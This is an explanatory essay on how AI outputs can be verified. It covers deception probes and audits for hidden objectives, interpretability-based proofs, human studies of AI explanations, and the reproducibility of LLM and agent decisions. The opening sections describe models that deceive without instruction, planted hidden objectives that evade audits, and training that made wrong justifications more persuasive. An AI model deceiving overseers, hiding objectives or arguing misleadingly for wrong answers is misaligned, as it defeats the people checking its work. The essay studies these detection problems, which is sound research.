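An overall score can also hide a failure on the cases that matter most. The detector in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) had an AUROC of 0.94 on a small model and 0.98 on a larger one. It separated honest responses from instructed deception almost perfectly, but it barely recognised deception that the model produced without being told to. Those cases made up only 122 of the larger model's 2,928 deceptive responses, so they hardly affected the overall score.

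A probe can do worse than chance on new data. *The Geometry of Lies* (2026) reports that earlier probes had relied on negation, writing style or how probable the text was. A probe that learned from its training data to treat negation as a sign of deception will rank honest examples as more deceptive than dishonest ones if the honest examples in the new data contain more negations. Better training data can help. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* found that adding examples in just four writing styles produced probes that also worked on unfamiliar styles.

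*AgentDecept* (2026) shows that a probe with a high AUROC can still miss many deceptive runs. Its probe for falsification by AI agents reached an AUROC of 0.979, but it caught 56.8% of the deceptive runs when the threshold was set for a 2% false-positive rate on neutral turns, and 18.9% at 1%. The deceptive agents ran on Gemini, but the researchers replayed their transcripts through another model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and probed that model's activations. The result is evidence that probes can classify suspicious text, but it does not show what happened inside Gemini.

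These figures show a weakness in Seth and Sankarapu's proposal. Under it, developers would let outside verifiers reproduce three results in a secure computing environment: a probe with an AUROC of at least 0.95, a patching experiment with a large enough effect, and a comparison showing that the mechanism appeared during safety training. A probe like the one in *AgentDecept* would meet the first threshold but miss four in five deceptive runs at a false-positive rate of 1%. It would be better to require a minimum detection rate at a fixed false-positive rate. The proposal also covers claims of the form "the model reliably refuses this request in this context", so reproducing all three results would not show whether the model has a hidden objective.

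### What a clean result is worth

When a method finds a feature and an intervention confirms that it affects behaviour, the auditor has evidence that the feature is present. The value of a negative result depends on the method's miss rate, the share of real cases it fails to detect.

Suppose one model in ten has a hidden objective, and a method for inspecting models' internals wrongly flags 1% of the models without one. If the method misses 5% of real cases, a clean result lowers the probability of a hidden objective from 10% to about 0.6%. If it misses 81%, the probability falls only to 8.3%. An auditor who does not know the miss rate cannot tell how much a clean result lowers the probability.

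Measuring the miss rate requires models known to have hidden objectives, which in practice means planting those objectives. The *AuditBench* results suggest that the rate depends heavily on the planting method. Averaged over all the tools, the investigator succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest kind of model and 22.2% on the hardest. Sheshadri and colleagues add that planted behaviours may be easier to find than ones that emerge during ordinary training, so a miss rate measured on planted cases is probably too low.

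The problem may be worse for deception. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) says that models may have no single "deception" feature that is active whenever they deceive, and that simpler kinds of deception will probably each have their own mechanism. If so, a probe's miss rate on one kind of deception would be a poor guide to its miss rate on another.

### Turning an explanation into a guarantee

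There is a stricter way to use an explanation, which is to make it carry a mathematical proof. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained 151 very small transformers, the type of network behind language models, to read four whole numbers between 0 and 63 and output the largest. Each had one layer and one attention head, the component that decides how much weight to give each number. The researchers wanted to prove a lower limit $b$ on the model's average score over all inputs:

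$$\mathbb{E}_{(l,t)\sim\mathcal{D}}\bigl[f(l, M(t))\bigr] \ge b.$$

Here $M(t)$ is the model's output for input $t$, $l$ is the right answer, $\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution of inputs, and $f$ is 1 for a correct output and 0 for a wrong one.

The simplest proof is to run the model on all 16.8 million possible sequences. This gives the exact accuracy but soon becomes infeasible as sequences get longer. An explanation of how the model works allows a shorter proof. The weights show that the attention head attends more to larger numbers, about 3.4 times more for each step up, and copies the numbers it attends to.

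One proof uses the fact that attention blends its inputs. If the model is right on certain simple sequences containing at most three different numbers, it must also be right on mixtures of them. For example, to cover 5, 9, 20, 7, it is enough to check sequences made up of 20, 7 and 5, of 20, 7 and 9, and of 20 and 7 alone. Shorter proofs use more of the explanation. They group all the numbers well below the maximum, assume the worst case within each group, and count the whole group as errors if the model fails in that case.

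| Proof | Approximate operations | Accuracy proved, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check only the simple sequences | 34 million | 95.31% |
| Also group the small numbers | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Similar, with a cruder limit on one unexplained part | 2 million | 0.0003% |

The explanation can be turned into a guarantee because the proof assumes the worst case for everything the explanation leaves out. The general theorem holds for any model of this design, so a mistaken explanation gives a weak bound but never a false one. The bound therefore also measures how good the explanation is, and *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends the method for this purpose, since an accurate and simple explanation should yield a tight bound from a short proof.

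The bottom row of the table shows why the method is hard to scale. Small unexplained parts do little harm in the real model, but a proof that must allow for them combining in the worst possible way can guarantee almost nothing. Gross and colleagues expect this problem to get worse as errors pass through more layers.

Later work has made partial progress, including proofs of tighter bounds for small networks that learn operations from group theory, a branch of algebra. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) shows how, in principle, to derive a proof from a crosscoder, a relative of the autoencoder that covers many layers at once, instead of writing each proof by hand. The method gave meaningful bounds for single layers of a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories, but its bound for the whole model was too loose to guarantee anything. Ladner and Althoff, also working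 one layer at a time, proved limits on how far an autoencoder can depart from GPT-2's activations when someone replaces words with synonyms. Retraining the autoencoder cut the limit by about 90%, but they could still guarantee the survival of only two or three of the twenty strongest features.

Even a proof about a full-sized model might not rule out a hidden objective. A proved average accuracy of 95.31% allows errors on nearly 800,000 of the 16.8 million sequences, and a model with a hidden objective might act on it in far fewer cases. An auditor would need a proof that covers every input, along with a formal definition of a hidden objective for the proof to use, and none of these papers provides one.

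## Whether explanations help people catch errors

An explanation helps verify an output only when someone uses it to decide whether to accept or reject that output. Even a faithful explanation of a wrong answer does not help a reader who cannot tell from it that the answer is wrong. To test whether explanations help, researchers give people a mixture of right and wrong AI answers, show explanations to only some of the people, and compare how well each group tells right answers from wrong ones. Measuring only trust or agreement would be misleading, because a person who accepted every answer would score high on both without catching any errors.

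### Clinicians and a biased model

In a randomised study published in JAMA in 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues gave 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants nine written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, with laboratory results and chest X-rays. The clinicians judged whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. In six of the cases they also saw an AI model's predictions. For 226 clinicians, a heatmap on the X-ray showed which areas the model had relied on, while the other 231 saw only the predictions.

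Some predictions came from a reasonably accurate model and others from models that the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model rated pneumonia as highly likely whenever the patient was 80 or older. Malcom and Smith report in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* that the model's heatmap highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density.

Without AI, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. The Hospitalist reports that the accurate model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points without heatmaps and 4.4 with them. The biased models lowered it by 11.3 points without heatmaps and 9.1 with them, so the heatmaps prevented little of the loss. Jabbour said the team had made the faulty heatmaps obvious and expected clinicians to notice them.

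A heatmap does not show whether the patient has pneumonia, so a clinician who sees the wrong part of the X-ray highlighted has to infer that the model is unreliable, set its prediction aside and make the diagnosis unaided. The study was an online survey, and clinicians might be more careful with real patients.

Other medical studies leave the question open. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time on their own, 87.7% with an AI prediction, and 88.5% with both a prediction and a heatmap, but the last increase was not statistically significant. In *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, explanations helped, but all the AI advice was correct, so the experiment could not test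 whether explanations help people reject bad advice.

### Agreement with right and wrong advice

Several early studies reported that explanations improved people's decisions. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) pointed out that the AI in those studies was more accurate than the people it advised. Anything that made people agree with the AI more often would have improved their scores, and they would have scored even higher by accepting every answer.

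Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. They recruited 1,626 online workers and kept about 100 in each group after screening. The workers judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered questions from a law school admission test. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the test questions. Some workers saw only its recommendation and confidence. Others also saw an explanation, which highlighted influential words in a review or gave a short argument for an answer to a question.

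On the beer reviews, people were right 82% of the time working alone, 89% when they saw the AI's recommendation and confidence, and 88% when the AI also explained its choice. Adding explanations did not significantly improve accuracy over showing the recommendation and confidence on any of the three tasks. On the beer reviews and the test questions, explaining the AI's choice raised accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong, and these effects roughly cancelled out.

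The book reviews were an exception, because explanations improved accuracy on them by 5% even when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could spot the AI's mistakes on these reviews without help, and so learned to rely on it less. Poor explanations probably don't fully account for the disappointing results, because explanations prepared by a human expert did not significantly improve accuracy either.

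### Language models that argue for their answers

The AI in both studies was much less capable than today's language models, which can write a fluent argument for almost any answer. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested such arguments on people who mostly could not work out the answers themselves. They gave 125 high school graduates eight problems each in mathematics, physics and chemistry from an Indian engineering entrance exam, along with answers from DeepSeek-R1, half of which were wrong. Each experimental group had 25 people, and participants earned a bonus for each answer they judged correctly.

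| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| With the model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |
| With a summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| With an argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| With arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning and one-sided arguments persuade people to accept answers whether or not they are right, and that only arguments on both sides help people tell the difference. Their figures fit this for the one-sided argument but not for the reasoning. People who saw the full reasoning accepted many more right answers and no more wrong ones, and people who saw the summary accepted slightly more right answers and slightly fewer wrong ones. With only about 100 judgments of wrong answers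 in each arm, even the seven-point improvement from two-sided arguments could easily be due to chance. In every arm, people accepted roughly half of the wrong answers.

Participants also rated whether each explanation helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer. They said yes for only 56.5% of DeepSeek-R1's actual reasoning, but for 83% of the one-sided arguments, which a different model had written afterwards.

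Explanations may add little for people who can already check the answers. In *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026), Zhu, Truong and colleagues asked 19 undergraduates who had passed a mathematics test to judge a model's answers to competition problems. The students judged correctly 83.6% of the time when they saw only the answer and 80.9% when they also saw the model's justification. The justifications did not noticeably help, but the sample is too small to establish that they do harm.

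To study more cases, Zhu and colleagues used three language models as judges, which agreed moderately well with the students. They sorted the answers into four groups, according to whether the answer was right and whether a judge had assessed it correctly without the justification. Their measure is the judges' average accuracy across the groups once they have the justification:

$$v_{\text{bal}} = \tfrac{1}{4}\left(v_{\text{FP}} + v_{\text{TN}} + v_{\text{FN}} + v_{\text{TP}}\right).$$

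FP stands for wrong answers the judge initially accepted, TN for wrong answers it initially rejected, FN for right answers it initially rejected, and TP for right answers it initially accepted. A judge that accepts everything scores 0 on FP and TN and 1 on FN and TP, for an average of 0.5, which is no better than guessing.

More accurate models tended to score lower on this measure, mainly because their wrong answers were harder to detect. This may be partly because their remaining mistakes are on harder questions, but training may also contribute. When developers trained one small model, Tulu 3.1, to produce answers that people prefer, the judges' accuracy on wrong answers they had first accepted fell from 71.7% to 60.2%. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the training made bad justifications more convincing.

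The judges benefited from new information, but not from reworded justifications or statements of how confident the model was. For mathematics, the new information came from comparing the answer with the model's other attempts at the same problem, and for factual questions it came from checking claims against an outside source.

### Explanations that are cheap to check

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves people's decisions only to the extent that it lets them check the answer. Its example is an AI that claims a maze has a way out. Without an explanation, a person has to solve the maze to check the claim. If the AI also draws the route, the person only has to check whether it crosses a wall, which takes far less work. A valid route proves the claim, but if the route is invalid, the maze may still have a way out.

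Fok and Weld reviewed 29 earlier results to see whether people working with an AI did better than either the people or the AI alone. They did in all five cases where the explanation let people check the AI's answer. In 21 of the other 24, people working with the AI did no better than the better of the two alone. In the remaining three they did better, but they also did so when they saw only the AI's recommendation and confidence, without an explanation. However, Fok and Weld decided which explanations counted as checkable after the results were known.

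*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) provides more direct evidence from five maze experiments with 731 participants in total. How often people followed wrong advice depended on the difficulty of the maze, the difficulty of the explanation and the payment for a correct answer. People seem to weigh the effort of checking against its benefits, so an explanation that takes as much work as the original task is unlikely to change their behaviour.

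In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested a similar idea with a language model at Google DeepMind. Participants judged whether sentences written by Gemini were factually accurate. An AI assistant searched the web, selected quotations, wrote out its reasoning and reached a verdict. The researchers varied how much of this they showed to each of ten groups, which averaged 72 people. The main comparison used the 280 sentences on which the assistant was least confident, where its verdicts were right only 60.5% of the time.

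People working alone judged 69.3% of these sentences correctly. When they saw the search results and quotations but not the reasoning or verdict, they judged 73.3% correctly, the only significant improvement over working alone. This evidence raised accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% when the assistant's hidden verdict was right and did no harm when it was wrong. People who also saw the reasoning and verdict reached 86% when the assistant was right, but did significantly worse than people working alone when it was wrong.

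Readers can compare a quotation with the sentence in question and reach a different conclusion from the assistant's. The verdict gives them nothing to compare, and the reasoning leads them towards that verdict. Showing people two opposing cases neither helped nor harmed them here, although it had looked promising in Palod and colleagues' experiment.

When Jain and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same pool of participants, who were now more practised, the search results and quotations no longer made a significant difference. Showing everything, including the assistant's confidence, made people less accurate than when they worked alone. A company that tests an explanation tool on new reviewers may therefore overestimate how much it helps experienced ones.

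Evidence also helped participants in a fact-checking study in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*. They often used the evidence accompanying explanations to recognise those that were persuasive but misleading, and the explanations did not make them rely more on wrong answers. In *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension*, members of the public interpreted radiology reports. In some cases where both they and the AI had been wrong, seeing the AI's unpersuasive explanation led them to the right answer, perhaps because it made them reconsider their own answer.

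Omitted evidence is much harder to check. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) put errors into models' stated reasoning and found that omissions were the hardest for people to detect. People who missed an error trusted the model about as much as people who had read sound reasoning. Accurate quotations could mislead in the same way if the assistant left out one that contradicted them.

The lender in the first section gave the reason "income too low", which left the applicant nothing to check. If the letter had said "we used an annual income of 4,000", she would have seen the error at once, because she knows what she earns.

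### Is demonstrated reliability enough?

If explanations so often fail to help, perhaps people should verify an AI system by measuring how often it is right. The philosopher Alex John London argued for this in medicine in 2019. He pointed out that doctors' understanding of causes is often incomplete or mistaken, and that they already prescribe treatments such as lithium because trials show they work, without fully knowing why. Patients may be worse off if requiring an explanation means accepting a less accurate model.

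In 2021, Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma argued that people may reasonably trust an opaque algorithm when it comes from a process that usually gives correct results and there is evidence of this, such as validation tests and a record of successful use. They noted that deciding how to treat a patient also involves ethical judgment, so trusting an algorithm does not mean doctors should simply follow its outputs. Ken-Dror Feldman and Benoliel (2025) extend the argument to regulation in *Beyond Explainability*. They want independent bodies to validate high-risk systems before and after release, but say this should not become an excuse for keeping systems opaque.

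The strongest objection is that past reliability predicts future reliability only if new cases resemble the old ones in the ways that affect the model's accuracy. Suppose a diagnostic model is right for 95% of patients under 80 but only 45% of older ones. If one test patient in ten is over 80, its measured accuracy is 90%. At a hospital where half the patients are over 80, the same model will be 70% accurate.

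London's side can reply that drugs have the same problem, and that the remedy is to test the model on the new patients too. This is a good reply when the testers know which differences to look for, but with an opaque model they may not. A dependence on the make of X-ray machine, for example, is less obvious than one on age. Ken-Dror Feldman and Benoliel acknowledge that the limits of validation in changing systems still need research.

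The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that high-stakes decisions should use models that people can understand directly, such as a short list of rules or a points score. She objected to explaining an opaque model afterwards because the explanation cannot match the model in every case. If it did, it could replace the model. She also argued that for tables of meaningful data, such as criminal or credit records, an interpretable model can often be about as accurate as an opaque one. People can see how the interpretable model uses each figure and find mistakes in the data.

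Whether interpretable models are accurate enough depends on the task. Rudin's case for them is strong in credit scoring, where a lender can build both an interpretable model and a black-box model and compare their accuracy. It is much weaker for open-ended language tasks, because nobody has built an interpretable model that performs as well as a large language model.

Being able to read a model also does not guarantee better decisions. Fok and Weld cite studies in which interpretable models gave people no significant advantage over explanations added afterwards. But those studies measured decisions about individual cases, and understanding a model may be more useful to the people who build it. Fresz, Göbels and colleagues interviewed 15 experts on AI and certification for *The Contribution of XAI for the Safe Development and Certification of AI* (2024). They concluded that explanation methods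 can help developers find biases and faults, but will probably contribute little to certification, which needs complete and correct information about a system.

The biased pneumonia model shows why interpretability and reliability tests are both useful. If it had been a points score that added points for being over 80, a developer could have seen that rule before any clinician used the model. The developer would still have needed patient data to decide how many points to give for age.

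## When a result can be reproduced, and what that shows

A hospital that doubts a model's published accuracy, or a bank that doubts one of its own refusals, can rerun the system and check whether the result is the same. For decades, computational scientists have asked for the means to do this. The National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) traces the demand to pioneers such as Jon Claerbout. In his view, an article about computational science only advertises the scholarship, which is the software and instructions that produced the figures. A matching result shows different things depending on who did the rerun, what they reran, and whether the system has changed since it produced the original result.

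### Four meanings of "the same result"

Suppose a hospital team reports that its model detects pneumonia with 90% accuracy. The result is repeatable if the same team runs its test again with the same setup and gets 90%. It is reproducible if a university downloads the team's code, data and settings and also gets 90%. It is replicable if a second hospital reaches the same conclusion with its own patients, or with a program it wrote independently.

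Recovering a past decision is different from all of these. A patient may ask why the model cleared her X-ray last March, but the hospital has since updated the model. Running the X-ray again shows what the current model does, and the hospital can only assume that the old one did the same.

Writers use "reproducibility" and "replicability" inconsistently. Until 2020 the Association for Computing Machinery, the main professional body for computer scientists, used them the other way round. People also disagree about what has to match. Odd Erik Gundersen, writing for the OECD, distinguishes three cases: the rerun gives an identical output, the outputs differ but the same analysis leads to the same conclusion, or a different analysis leads to the same conclusion. Two answers from a language model that differ by a comma fail the strictest test, though few people would care. If one answer approves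 a loan and the other refuses it, the difference matters even if the wording is similar.

### Why the same prompt can give different answers

At each step, a language model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of one). The software then usually picks a token at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is, and at temperature zero the software always takes the most probable token. Even then, the same prompt often gives different answers on different runs.

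The explanation starts with rounding. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits and has to add 1,230, 4 and 4:

$$(1230 + 4) + 4 \;\to\; 1230 + 4 \;\to\; 1230, \qquad 1230 + (4 + 4) \;=\; 1230 + 8 \;\to\; 1240.$$

On the left, 1,234 rounds down to 1,230, so each 4 is lost. On the right, the two 4s are added first to make 8, and 1,238 rounds up to 1,240. Real computers keep more digits, but they have the same problem. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 blog post from Thinking Machines Lab, includes a demonstration in which a program got 102 different totals by adding the same eight numbers in different orders.

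Rounding explains why the order matters but not why it changes. Thinking Machines Lab rejects the common explanation that it changes because the many cores of the graphics processors (GPUs) running these models work in parallel and may finish in an unpredictable order. When its researchers repeated one large matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU, the results were bit-for-bit identical. They add that when a language model produces text, its calculations normally include no step whose result depends on which core finishes first.

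They blame batch size instead. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the software divides up the additions according to the batch's size. Each core can work through a whole sum alone when the batch is large, but a small batch would leave some cores idle, so the software splits a long sum among several of them and then adds the partial totals. This changes the order of addition and therefore the rounding, so an answer can depend on how busy the server was when the request arrived. The server would give the same answers if every user sent exactly the same requests at the same moments, but no single user can arrange that.

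The researchers asked Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. They got 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token they split: 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". After that the model was continuing different texts, so the answers could diverge further.

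The researchers then rewrote the relevant routines so that the order of addition no longer depended on the batch, and all 1,000 answers came out the same. Changing the suspected cause removed the effect, which supports their diagnosis well. But the new routines were slower. A smaller model took 26 seconds to answer 1,000 requests with the standard software, 55 seconds with the first deterministic version and 42 with an improved one. Later that month, LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reported an average slowdown of about 34%, compared with about 62% for the 42-second version. A company can get identical answers if it runs its own model and accepts slower service.

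### Precision, hardware and long answers

Fixing the order of addition on one machine does not guarantee matching results on another, because a different GPU or software version may divide the work differently. To measure how much the hardware matters, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran four small models at temperature zero on 12 setups, combining two GPU types, two GPU counts and three batch sizes. They also varied the number format. BF16, the usual choice, stores each number in 16 bits with few significant digits. FP16 also uses 16 bits but keeps a few more digits, and FP32 uses 32 bits and keeps many more.

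The table gives the standard deviation, in percentage points, of each model's accuracy across the 12 setups. The problems are from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition.

| Model | BF16 | FP16 | FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning) | 9.15 | 5.74 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B (reasoning) | 4.60 | 6.00 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 1.30 | 0 |

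The test has only 30 problems, so 9.15 points is less than three problems. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, the same model's accuracy varied by about one point. But researchers publish results on the 30-problem test. If two equally good methods each varied as much as this model did on that test, and each was run once on a different machine, a ten-point gap between them would be unremarkable. FP32 removed the variation on the 30-problem test and nearly removed it on the larger set, but it uses more memory and makes the arithmetic slower. Yuan and colleagues reduce the memory use by storing the model in 16 bits and calculating in 32.

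Reasoning models' outputs are the hardest to reproduce because they are long. If each token had one chance in a thousand of coming out differently, a 100-token answer would change about 10% of the time and a 1,000-token answer about 63% of the time. The real chance varies greatly from token to token. In one example from Yuan and colleagues, the model assigned "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% on one setup, but on another "have" was more likely by a hundredth of a percentage point.

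Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) measured these shifts in *Beyond Reproducibility*. They ran the same prompts 50 times alongside a changing mix of other prompts, on four types of GPU, and recorded the probabilities of the ten most likely candidates for each token. About 90% of those probabilities moved by less than 0.01 percentage points, and roughly 1% moved by as much as five points. The movement was concentrated in probabilities between about 0.1 and 0.9.

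The reason lies in how a model turns scores into probabilities. With only two candidate tokens, whose scores are $z_1$ and $z_2$, the first has probability

$$p_1 = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(z_1 - z_2)}}.$$

If rounding raises the difference between the scores by 0.1, a probability of 0.5 becomes 0.525, but a probability of 0.99 only becomes 0.991. Rounding therefore matters mainly where the model was nearly undecided. Model size, from 270 million to 12 billion parameters, had little effect on the size of the shifts, but larger batches produced larger shifts.

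Fu and colleagues suggest that an auditor might be able to estimate how unstable an answer is from a single run, by counting the tokens where two candidates were close. This would help an auditor who can't do 1,000 reruns, but they have not yet tested it. Their experiments used one GPU at a time, one number format and English exam questions, and they expect that using several GPUs together could add further variation.

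### Replaying an agent

An agent acts on what it reads, so a different token can lead to a different action. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, use the example of a customer support agent that receives the same complaint twice. It checks the customer's account in one run and passes the case to a person in the other.

Someone who wants to replay the first run can fix the random seed, the number from which the software generates its "random" choices, but this controls only the choice of tokens. A database row or web page may still change, a service may time out, and the load on the provider's server may differ. Hydari and Iqbal recommend saving the exact text the model received, including retrieved documents and the list of available tools, and replaying recorded tool results instead of calling the tools again.

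A replay that uses recorded results repeats any errors in them. If the order database wrongly listed a parcel as delivered, the agent will refuse the refund again.

### Rebuilding a trained model

Outsiders can check that ordinary software came from its published source code if the build is reproducible, meaning that anyone who compiles the same source with the same tools gets a bit-for-bit identical file. A user can compare the program's fingerprint, like those in a hash chain, with the fingerprint of an independent build. A mismatch is a reason to suspect that someone tampered with the program while building it. The Debian project, which produces a widely used version of the Linux operating system, has worked for years to make its builds reproducible.

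A developer might similarly claim that its model came from certain data and code. Hatta (2026), in *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft*, a paper about software licensing, explains why outsiders can seldom check this by rebuilding the model. Besides the code and data, they would need the training settings, the exact sequence of random numbers used in training, the exact versions of all the software, and the same hardware. Many developers can't legally share their data, which may contain personal information or copyrighted text. The Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI therefore requires only enough information for a skilled person to build a "substantially equivalent" system.

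A model rebuilt from all the same ingredients may still not match the original. Training repeatedly adjusts billions of numbers, and each adjustment starts from the last, so a rounding difference in an early step affects all the later ones. Small numerical differences can have visible effects. In one experiment at Thinking Machines Lab, the software that generated a model's practice answers rounded differently from the software that trained it on them, and the model's performance collapsed partway through training. It did not collapse when the researchers made the two match exactly, or when they corrected for the difference statistically.

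Hatta also reports cases in which exact rebuilding worked. One research team recorded and replayed the random choices made during training, and replaced the routines whose results varied between runs. It reproduced six open-source models and one commercial model exactly. According to the guidance for PyTorch, a common training framework, training can be repeatable on one platform and one release of the software, but generally not across platforms. A developer that plans for exact rebuilding from the start can therefore achieve it, though few outsiders could pay to retrain the largest models.

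If a rebuilt program differs from the published one, someone has to explain why, but a rebuilt model can differ just because a GPU added some numbers in another order. The developer may also have lied about the data, and the mismatch alone doesn't show which happened. An exact match would be strong evidence for the developer's account of how it made the model, but not for the quality of the data, because the rebuild would use any wrong labels in the original data too.

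### When the system has changed

Banks have to justify a refusal months later, often with a system that has since changed. *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech* (Han, 2026), an August preprint, tests what happens when banks try to reproduce a refusal.

The simplest of Han's four studies involves no language model. He trained a credit model on 5,808 real applications for home equity credit, then trained an updated version on 7,745 with the same code and thresholds. On 1,937 further applications, the two versions were almost equally good at ranking applicants by risk, with AUROCs of 0.7901 and 0.7899. Each version gave the same answers whenever he reran it, but the two versions reached different decisions on 23 of the applications.

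For one of the 23 applications, the old version estimated a risk of 0.5580 and refused it, because the threshold for refusal was 0.55. The new version estimated 0.5488 and referred the application to a person. The old version's scores for all 23 were within 0.0161 of a threshold. An auditor who has only the new version cannot reproduce the refusal or use that version to explain it. A log of the old score and the threshold would show what had happened, but testing the stated reasons for the refusal requires the old model. Han had kept it, and when he changed three of the applicant's figures one at a time, each change turned the refusal into a referral, as expected from the stated reasons.

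A bank can keep a copy of a small model like this one, but usually not of a language model that it rents. In another study, Han gave 32 invented cases about credit, trading, money laundering and investment portfolios to four successive releases of Claude Opus, spread over 185 days. He ran each case three times and took the most common decision. The second release agreed with the first on all 32 cases, and the third agreed on 29. Every changed decision was more cautious, such as "hold" instead of "buy". The cases that changed under the third release were not the ones that changed under the fourth, so a bank that knew the overall rate of agreement would still not know which of its old decisions to check.

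Some of the newer decisions may have been better, but they cause the same difficulty for an auditor, who needs to know what the bank's system did at the time.

Providers can also withdraw the controls that a rerun needs. Claude Opus 5, for example, rejects requests that set the temperature to zero. Han ran it 960 times with the provider's settings, and once it referred a credit application that it otherwise approved, giving a reasonable-sounding argument about a single missed payment. Claude Haiku 4.5, which still accepts a temperature of zero, departed from its usual decision once in 320 runs. Han presents these results as proof that a rented model is not guaranteed to repeat its decisions exactly, but warns against reading them as error rates, because one event is too few to estimate a rate.

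### Repeatable for the wrong reason

How a company arranges its agents can change decisions as much as a new model does. Han compared a single agent with a chain of ten, in which the first few read the case, the rest read only other agents' reports, and a final agent decided. Both designs used the same small model, Llama 3.2 with three billion parameters, at temperature zero. Each design reached the same decision every time Han repeated a case, yet the two agreed on only 16 of the 32 cases. Each case allowed two or three possible decisions, so two designs choosing at random would have agreed on between a third and a half of the cases. Repeatability showed that each design was consistent, but not which one, if either, was right.

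Agents can also reach the same decision by different routes. When Han left the temperature at its default and ran the ten-agent chain ten times per case, the agents' written reports differed between runs in all 32 cases, but the final decision differed in only 25. Much of the difference between reports was probably harmless variation in wording. Han tried to separate wording from substance by comparing only the numbers and recommendations in the reports, and no design with several agents produced the same ones in every run of any case. But that test gets harder to pass with every agent added, so it can't show how much the reasoning had changed.

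A system can also be repeatable because it has stopped telling cases apart. To detect this, Han measures how evenly a system spreads its decisions. If $q_\ell$ is the share of cases that receive decision $\ell$, and $L$ decisions are possible, the measure is

$$D = \frac{-\sum_{\ell} q_\ell \log q_\ell}{\log L}.$$

$D$ is 1 if the system uses all the possible decisions equally often and 0 if it gives every case the same decision. If there are three possible decisions, and the system gives one to 30 of 32 cases and another to the remaining two, $D$ is 0.213.

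Han gave 32 real credit applications to the single agent at temperature zero. The old credit model had refused 12 of them, referred 10 and approved 10. The agent reproduced its decisions and entire written record exactly every time, which gave it a perfect repeatability score. It also approved all 32 applications, and $D$ was 0. Longer chains of agents, run at the default temperature, failed in a similar way. A chain of 50 agents refused 30 of the 32 applications, and a chain built on a larger model referred 30.

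The comparison is with another model's decisions because Han doesn't report which applicants repaid. But the applications were chosen to include both safe and risky ones, so an agent that approves everyone is ignoring the difference. $D$ is only a warning sign, since a system that decided by the applicant's birthday could score close to 1.

These studies are limited because Han is the only author, the agent experiments use 32 cases at a time, and the longer chains ran mostly on models far weaker than those a bank would choose. Adding agents also lengthened the text they had to read and changed how they were connected, so the experiments don't isolate what made the decisions collapse. None of the figures is an estimate of how often this happens in industry. The examples do prove that a perfectly repeatable system can be useless, since proving that takes only one example. The result for the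 updated credit model is the most likely to hold elsewhere, because any change to a scoring model can move a few applicants across a fixed threshold.

### Why reruns miss a constant error

A standard result in statistics explains why a rerun cannot detect some errors. Let $\theta$ be the true value of a quantity and $\hat\theta$ the value that one run of a study reports. Averaged over many runs, the squared error splits into two parts:

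$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(\hat\theta - \theta)^2\bigr] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\bigl[(\hat\theta - \mathbb{E}\hat\theta)^2\bigr]}_{\text{variance}} + \underbrace{(\mathbb{E}\hat\theta - \theta)^2}_{\text{bias}^2}.$$

The error $\hat\theta - \theta$ is the run's difference from the average run plus the average run's difference from the truth. Squaring this sum and averaging over runs gives the two terms above and a cross term, which is zero because the runs' differences from their own average cancel out.

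Suppose a diagnostic model is right for 70% of new patients, but a flaw in the test inflates its score, and three runs report 84%, 85% and 86%. The variance is about 0.67. The average of 85% is 15 points too high, so the squared bias is 15², or 225. Someone comparing the runs can calculate the variance but not the bias, which requires knowing the true figure of 70%. More runs would measure the average more precisely but wouldn't reduce the bias.

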